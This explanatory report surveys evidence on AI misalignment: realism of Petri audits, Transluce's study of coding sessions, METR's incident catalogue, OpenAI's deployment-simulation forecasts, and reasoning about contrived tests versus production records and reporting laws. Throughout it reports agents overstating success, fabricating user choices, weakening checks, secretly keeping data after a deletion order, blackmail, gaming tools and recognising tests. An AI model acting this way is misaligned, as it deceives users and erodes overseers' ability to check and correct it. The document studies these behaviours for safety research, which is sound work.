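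Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make Petri's audits more realistic in two ways. In one, a copy of the tested model criticises anything artificial in the auditor's next message, the auditor revises the message, and the copy picks the most realistic version. In the other, they run the tested model inside the same software that programmers use with it. They then asked the model to compare an audit with a transcript of real use. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would rate the audit as more realistic half the time. The first method raised that share from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5, but every model they tested could still pick out most audits.

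Copies of the tested model both improved the audits and judged them, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases. But unprompted remarks about testing, which other models scored, also fell, though less clearly for GPT-5.5.

Three of the four models also misbehaved more in the more realistic audits. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, more often went along with harm that was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less, because many of its failures had been drastic steps it took when it saw documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a human, and the realistic audits rarely combined all three conditions. The realistic audits also strayed further from the subject they were meant to test. Longer audits with more attempts, at the same cost, found more misbehaviour, but their conversations were less realistic.

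### What coding agents do for real users

Some production evidence comes from single reports. Lynch and colleagues cite an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a researcher's experience with agents overstating what they have done. The researcher acknowledges giving agents long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, which probably makes such misbehaviour more common and more visible.

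That account led Transluce, a research group, to try to measure how often coding agents misbehave. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), it examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from its own staff. One AI model judged each session against detailed written rules, and another challenged every verdict of severe misbehaviour. Severe misbehaviour had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, and honest mistakes didn't count. In one severe case, a tool for asking the user questions returned 16 blank answers, and the agent made up a choice for each one and recorded them as the user's decisions.

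| Share of sessions in which the agent | Public dataset | Transluce's own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated its success | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Did so severely | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Weakened a check on its work without permission | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Did so severely | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The two columns differ so much that neither represents coding agents in general. Differences in the tasks, the models and the users' instructions may all contribute to the gap. One user accounted for 41 of the severe cases of weakened checks in the public data, almost half the total, and without those cases the rate would be about 1.1%. That user had written detailed rules for reviewing code, which gave the agents more rules to break. An agent can't evade checks in a session that has none, so the rate per session depends on how often users set up checks as well as how often agents get round them.

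The figures for severe misbehaviour probably miss some cases, because the judges flagged only what a transcript could prove, and an agent that leaves out a step without saying so is hard to catch. The figures could also be too high, because some users who saw an agent skip a review simply gave it more work and may not have minded.

### A catalogue of 44 incidents

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, has collected the more serious cases. It began doing so for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed agents used inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. The collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. It leaves out tests designed to draw out misalignment.

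Even so, only part of the catalogue is evidence from production. METR saw 18 of the incidents in its own capability tests. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, and METR believes that most of these 24 happened in real use. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously.

The catalogue can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks they carried out and the selection of incidents was uneven at every stage. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and kept only those that looked most interesting in a quick review. Nearly half of the incidents come from Anthropic's reports, possibly only because Anthropic publishes more.

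METR can describe the kind of behaviour that occurs. In 25 of the incidents the agent both exceeded its instructions and deceived somebody, and in five the user might have missed the deception even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that did so would be the least likely to appear in the catalogue. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

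### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues tested directly whether evidence gathered before release predicts behaviour afterwards. Their method, which OpenAI published in June 2026 as deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. They take a random sample of conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
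3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. An AI grader with fixed instructions counts each known kind, and the resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader counts the same misbehaviours in real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. The sample left out business customers, OpenAI's coding tool and any conversation with an attached file.

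The replays did not look like tests. A fresh copy of GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with OpenAI's existing tests, which use deliberately hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover only forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence. Over three releases, 13 rates of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the hard prompts did so for seven.

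Three of the six misses by the hard prompts concerned extremist content. Every model had passed all of those prompts, so the prompts could not show any change. A harder set might have fixed this fault. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the score was a less impressive 20 to 16.

The release of GPT-5.4 was a stricter trial, because the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. (They had improved the method after the release, so the final forecasts did not come entirely before it.) These are some of the best and worst of the 20 forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies:

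| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Content about violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. They came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many rates barely changed between the two models, which made the assumption of no change hard to beat. The forecasts came closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. They also beat the estimates from the hard prompts in six of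 the nine categories where both existed, but the researchers corrected errors in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they don't present it as confirmation.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low, whereas assuming no change would have given an estimate about three times too low.

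To find the cause of the forecasting errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations matched real use, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the replay system and the live one. Those differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the replays ran on different software from the live product. They have since changed this, but only another round of forecasts can show whether the change worked.

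Finding an unlisted misbehaviour is a different task from forecasting a known one. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit, run on a simulation of that release, would have caught it in advance. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers a single, fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. For GPT-5.4, the audit found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. If the audit catches anything that occurs at least ten times, this result rules out new misbehaviours more common than about one in 35,000 conversations.

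A simulation of a million conversations will probably miss much rarer failures. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask a model with new abilities to do.

Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the researchers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the responses of those systems, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and similar aids, a judge mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Realistic sessions should help the forecasts,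 but they don't by themselves show that the forecasts are accurate.

### Public chats and Petri's rankings

Researchers outside an AI company can't see its private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from these chats were off by a factor of about 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for such old material. But Sheahan and Carroll found far larger errors for six behaviours connected with agents' work, which short chats seldom involve, such as misreporting whether a task is finished.

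To compare companies, they also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri. The two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Using a different OpenAI model as the judge barely changed the WildChat ranking.

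Petri's synthetic scenarios test for serious misbehaviour such as deception and resistance to oversight. In about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations, the user sent no more than two messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the two methods, and don't know which is right. One is that ordinary chats reflect a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. Cheap public data would then provide some evidence about serious misalignment. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily to bad requests. The agreement would then show only that both methods measure general quality, and would be little evidence about rare, serious failures.

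The models' ages could also explain some of the agreement between the two methods. Both show a similar trend over time, and any two measures that improve with each generation will rank old and new models in much the same order. A better test would compare models released at about the same time and use only Petri's scores for the most serious behaviour.

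## Applying the safety fields' methods to evidence of AI misalignment

Researchers generally accept that the behaviour in these transcripts occurred, but they disagree about how much to change their estimates of the risk after a bad result in a constructed scenario, or after a long period of ordinary work without a serious incident.

### The two positions

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compares studies of AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. It describes how the ape researchers collected striking moments, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without working out how often such signs would occur by chance. When Herb Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising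 it.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the AI studies, which often rely on anecdotes and lack control conditions. In their view, the blackmail result shows that a model can produce blackmail, but the scenario was so contrived that it shows little about how often models would do so in real use. They compare the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't predict how he behaves off stage. They want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

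Other researchers worry more about the risks that a quiet production record doesn't show. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith argues that a developer who relies on an AI's good motives will eventually give it an option that would be catastrophic if the AI took it. The developer can't safely test beforehand what the AI will choose, and may have no chance to correct a mistake afterwards. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned", but argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that this is weak evidence about future models, because people can still check what today's models do, and the misaligned ones have been easy to catch. Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode".

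Summerfield and colleagues' case for discounting bad behaviour in contrived tests is compatible with Carlsmith's case for discounting good behaviour in safe conditions. Someone who accepts both positions still has to decide what to believe about a model that fails a test and then works for months without trouble.

### A failed test and a clean record

The numbers in this example are invented. A company rents out an AI agent that maintains software. Researchers write a scenario in which a manager orders the agent to delete a project it has worked on for months. In 4 of 20 runs, the agent secretly keeps a copy and reports that it has deleted everything. In production, the agent has completed 10 million tasks, and nobody has noticed similar behavior.

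The test estimates only the second of the three factors in expected harm, the chance that the agent deceives its user when it gets such an order. The estimate is 20%, though with 20 runs anything from 8% to 42% is plausible. The estimate applies only to the order as the researchers wrote it.

The production record puts an upper limit on that chance multiplied by how often such orders arise. If users and monitors notice one deception in ten, the limit is 3/(10 million × 0.1), or three deceptions per million tasks. At that rate, a billion tasks next year could include up to 3,000 deceptions. The record is also consistent with the test. If the 20% is right, the record implies only that such orders arise in no more than about one task in 67,000.

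Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent would deceive its user after a fifth of real orders of this kind, and a 90% chance that it never would. The scenario has a 90% chance of producing a bad result if the hazard is real. That chance is still 30% if the hazard isn't real, because the researchers kept revising the scenario until something went wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, and a bad result raises the company's estimate from 10% to 25%. Someone fully persuaded by the actor comparison would put the chance of a bad result at 90% in both cases, so the result wouldn't change their estimate.

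The effect of the clean record depends almost entirely on how often the orders arise:

| Such an order arises once in | Deceptions expected if the hazard is real | Expected number noticed | Chance of a clean record if the hazard is real | Belief in the hazard afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million tasks | 0.2 | 0.02 | 98% | 25% |
| 1 million tasks | 2 | 0.2 | 82% | 21% |
| 100,000 tasks | 20 | 2 | 14% | 4% |
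| 10,000 tasks | 200 | 20 | 2 in a billion | Practically zero |

So the clean record is nearly worthless as evidence in the top row and close to conclusive in the bottom one. The company can find out which row applies before any failure occurs by searching its logs for such orders, including those the agent obeyed. If the second row applies, it would find about ten. Checking those ten cases thoroughly would provide better evidence than casually checking 10 million tasks. If reviewers found no deception in the ten, the belief that the agent is hazardous would fall from 25% to about 3%, because a hazardous agent would have only an 11% chance of obeying all ten orders.

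To decide what to do, the company also needs the third factor, the harm. Suppose that it hasn't done that review, that the second row applies, and that each deception costs $50,000. A billion tasks would include 1,000 such orders and, if the hazard is real, 200 deceptions costing $10 million in total. If the company believes there is a 21% chance that the hazard is real, the expected loss is $2.1 million. If having a person confirm every deletion would cost $500,000 in total, the company should do it, even though the agent is probably harmless.

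### A pass by a model that recognises the test

Suppose the company retrains the agent, and the new version passes the same scenario 100 times out of 100. If the hazard remained and the agent never recognised the test, the chance of a perfect score would be about 2 in 10 billion. If the hazard remained but the agent always recognised the test and then behaved well, a perfect score would be certain. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, as it was for emissions tests of Volkswagen's diesels.

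Partial recognition can be almost as bad. If the agent recognises the test in a random 90% of runs, it will fail about 2% of all runs and have a 13% chance of a perfect score. But if a clue in the scenario reveals the test in either every run or none, and there is a 90% chance that it does so in every run, the chance of a perfect score is also 90%. The second case is probably more realistic, because repeated runs contain the same clues. Ten different scenarios would therefore usually be more informative than another thousand runs of one.

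Summerfield and colleagues object that a model's ability to label a transcript as a test doesn't show that it recognises a test while taking part in one. If they are right, passed tests deserve somewhat more credit. But suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested caused some blackmail to return, so recognising a test probably affects behaviour in at least some cases.

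### Methods that transfer

User reports can reveal unexpected problems in AI, as they do in drugs. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not identified the problem beforehand, and it reversed the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this fault was easy to see and fun to share, and seemed to affect everyone. Covert misalignment has none of those features, and users who are successfully deceived by an agent have nothing to report.

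As in the other safety fields, the number of AI incident reports is a poor measure of how often incidents occur. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched a public database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase must have come from three entries that each covered many people, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. Most of the increase therefore reflects what organisations happened to publish, although the problem may also have grown.

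Negative controls could work better for AI than for drugs, because researchers can make as many as they need. Summerfield and colleagues describe a model that sometimes finishes its task and sometimes obeys an order to shut down. If it is just as inconsistent when given conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to choose, the shutdown result is weak evidence of self-preservation. They also criticise a chess study for counting unexpected moves as hacking, when the model may have just played badly.

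Developers can test automated graders in the same way. Suppose a grader flags 30 in every 100,000 production transcripts as deceptive, but also flags 25 in every 100,000 that people have checked and found honest. Most of the production flags are then probably false. Developers can also plant deceptions in some transcripts as positive controls and use the share the grader catches to estimate *s*, the detection rate in the bound. These controls must carry the same consequences as the real transcripts. A test of Claude Mythos Preview without the prospect of retraining would have greatly overstated how reliably it labelled refusals.

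How closely a study of insurance records imitated a drug trial best predicted whether their results agreed, and several researchers expect something similar for AI tests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a dilemma in a few lines and ask the model what it would do. A real agent might have to infer that it is about to be replaced from one email among many unrelated messages, and it could respond with any action its software allows. They acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary.

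*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with four sets of instructions. One set, meant to help users check answers, raised one model to the top score and had no measurable effect on another. The study did not measure misalignment, but if instructions affect misalignment just as unevenly across models, no single correction factor will convert test results into rates of misalignment in production.

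A realistic test may still look extreme. In reply to complaints about contrived pressure, *AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations* describes a way of running coding agents in which the prompt tells the agent to continue until it has met every criterion, and users are advised to start without guardrails. For agents run this way, a high-pressure scenario may be more realistic than a calm one. But researchers have too few serious production failures to check their tests against. OpenAI's forecasts mostly concerned fairly common misbehaviour, so nobody knows whether the results of realistic tests would match real use for sabotage or blackmail.

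AI researchers have a clear advantage over air crash investigators in studying single failures. A developer can rerun a model hundreds of times and change one detail each time, whereas investigators can't repeat a crash with one alarm removed. Carlsmith expects such experiments, run at computer speed, to teach researchers a great deal about what drives AI behaviour. However, a model's written reasoning is less reliable than a flight recorder. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, models often used a hint to answer a question without mentioning it.

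One failure can also prompt a search for others. In summer 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation without enough safeguards to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Investigators of TWA Flight 514 similarly learned of the other crew's earlier near miss.

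### Differences that weaken the evidence

Drugs usually stay on the market long enough for slow harms to emerge, but AI developers often replace a model within months, which weakens field evidence about slow harms. Field evidence about frequent failures is less affected, because a popular model can accumulate millions of conversations in days. After retraining, it is hard to justify carrying an old version's record over to the new one, as Zhao and colleagues did for cars, because retraining can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

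A model's behaviour may also change while in service. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that an AI could adopt misaligned goals in response to something it encounters only after release. This possibility weakens the evidence from pre-release tests, even if the model hid nothing during them.

Thousands of copies of one model are also much less independent than thousands of human workers. Suppose every copy would misbehave after the same trigger, such as news that the developer plans to retire the model, and such a trigger occurs on average once in five years. The chance of a year without failures would then be 82%, whether the copies had done a million tasks or a billion. A clean production record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the copies were independent. A single failure is more informative, because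 the other copies probably share the fault, as with a design fault found in one aircraft.

A model can reason about its situation, so passing a pre-release test is weaker evidence that it is aligned. An unfamiliar road test exposed Volkswagen's software, but a capable model might recognise even a new test. Hubinger expects models eventually to detect even tests built from real usage, because past usage always differs from future usage. Evidence from production is also weaker if a model suspects monitoring, since it may then behave better during ordinary work. Hubinger therefore wants more research into models' internal workings. A more capable model may get better at acting aligned in a test, but it won't obviously get better at doing so without thinking about it.

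Production evidence is weaker for outsiders because developers hold nearly all the data. The FDA can learn about a drug from insurers, but outsiders have no comparable source on most AI products. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 publicly known AI incidents and classed only 5% as detected by internal monitoring. Users, journalists, regulators and other outsiders found the rest. The sample probably omits many problems that companies found and fixed quietly, so the 5% doesn't measure how well internal monitoring works.

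Some harms may leave nobody able to observe a second case. This weakens all field evidence, because reports, failure rates and investigations depend on somebody being able to learn from a failure. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX after a second crash, but people who had permanently lost control of an AI system could not take it out of service. Constructed scenarios can't fully make up for the missing evidence, because researchers can't safely give a model a real chance to cause a catastrophe. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* still treats bad results in these scenarios as an urgent warning, partly because researchers can't fully explain or reliably prevent the behaviour.

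Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless. People can be confident that a friend wouldn't kill them, even if the friend has never had the opportunity, and engineers landed on the moon at the first attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) offer a partial substitute for observing rare failures. They estimate the probability that each test query will produce a harmful response, and extrapolate from how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries rises. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. But the method works only if future queries resemble past ones, so it could miss a danger that arises only when a model gains new abilities.

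AI developers can also limit what an agent can do without a person's approval, so that they rely less on the model behaving well. Britain's nuclear inspectors similarly relied less on safety software.

### Proposals that borrow from medicine and aviation

Dai and colleagues take the vaccine reporting system VAERS and NASA's confidential reporting system as models. They want anyone affected by an AI product to be able to report a bad experience. The system's operator would pool the reports over time and act when a pattern met some condition. As of June 2026, they knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

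Such a system would probably help with visible faults, but it would have the same weaknesses as drug reports, such as surges after publicity. NASA's confidential reporting is harder to copy, because a chatbot's user, unlike a pilot, often can't see what went wrong and gains nothing by reporting it. Developers' employees are more like pilots, but protection from retaliation gives them less reason to report than the FAA's waiver of penalties gives pilots.

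To calculate rates, Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts first specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analysts would then estimate harm and exposure separately, and give no answer if the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100. This method is sound, but the exposure figures seldom exist. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, had official mileage for driverless cars in California, but for deepfakes they had to use the number of stars programmers had given to popular software, which is a poor measure of how many fakes people make. Even for the cars, they concluded that a statistical model of press reports was inadequate without expert judgement.

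Others object that the proposals depend too much on large companies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to govern AI in use and drew lessons from drug monitoring and aviation reporting. The technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but they are reliable only if the company running the model cooperates. Matias and Zhang want independent reporting that also covers agents and openly available models. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that such models could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. Because the models run on local computers, nobody could rely on a developer's logs to trace the worm.

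### Reporting duties in late 2026

| Law | Who must report serious incidents | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models | In force since January 2026 |
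| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models, within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Mengesha and colleagues describe the European duties, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports the postponement. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the start date of California's law and lists New York's fines as up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. The Illinois deadlines come from Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state's audit duties don't begin until 2028.

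The state laws set a high threshold for reporting. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control counts as an incident if it causes death or injury. Most near misses, which are the main subject of aviation reporting, would therefore go unreported.

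California developers must report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its controls or monitoring if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But the definition published by the California Assembly excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is sensible for an incident register, which simulated incidents could easily overwhelm, but it means that the reports alone will omit some of the earliest evidence of a hazard.

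AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that the states' emphasis on transparency is the right start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) objects that the three state laws require reports without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. If a developer has already deleted the relevant logs, a state will have nothing like the wreckage that the NTSB examines, and perhaps little beyond the developer's own account.

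Outside researchers will see even less, because New York exempts the reports from its public records law, and the EU has no duty to combine or publish the reports it receives. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This could help states connect similar incidents, as the World Health Organization does by pooling drug reports, but outside researchers still couldn't check the conclusions.
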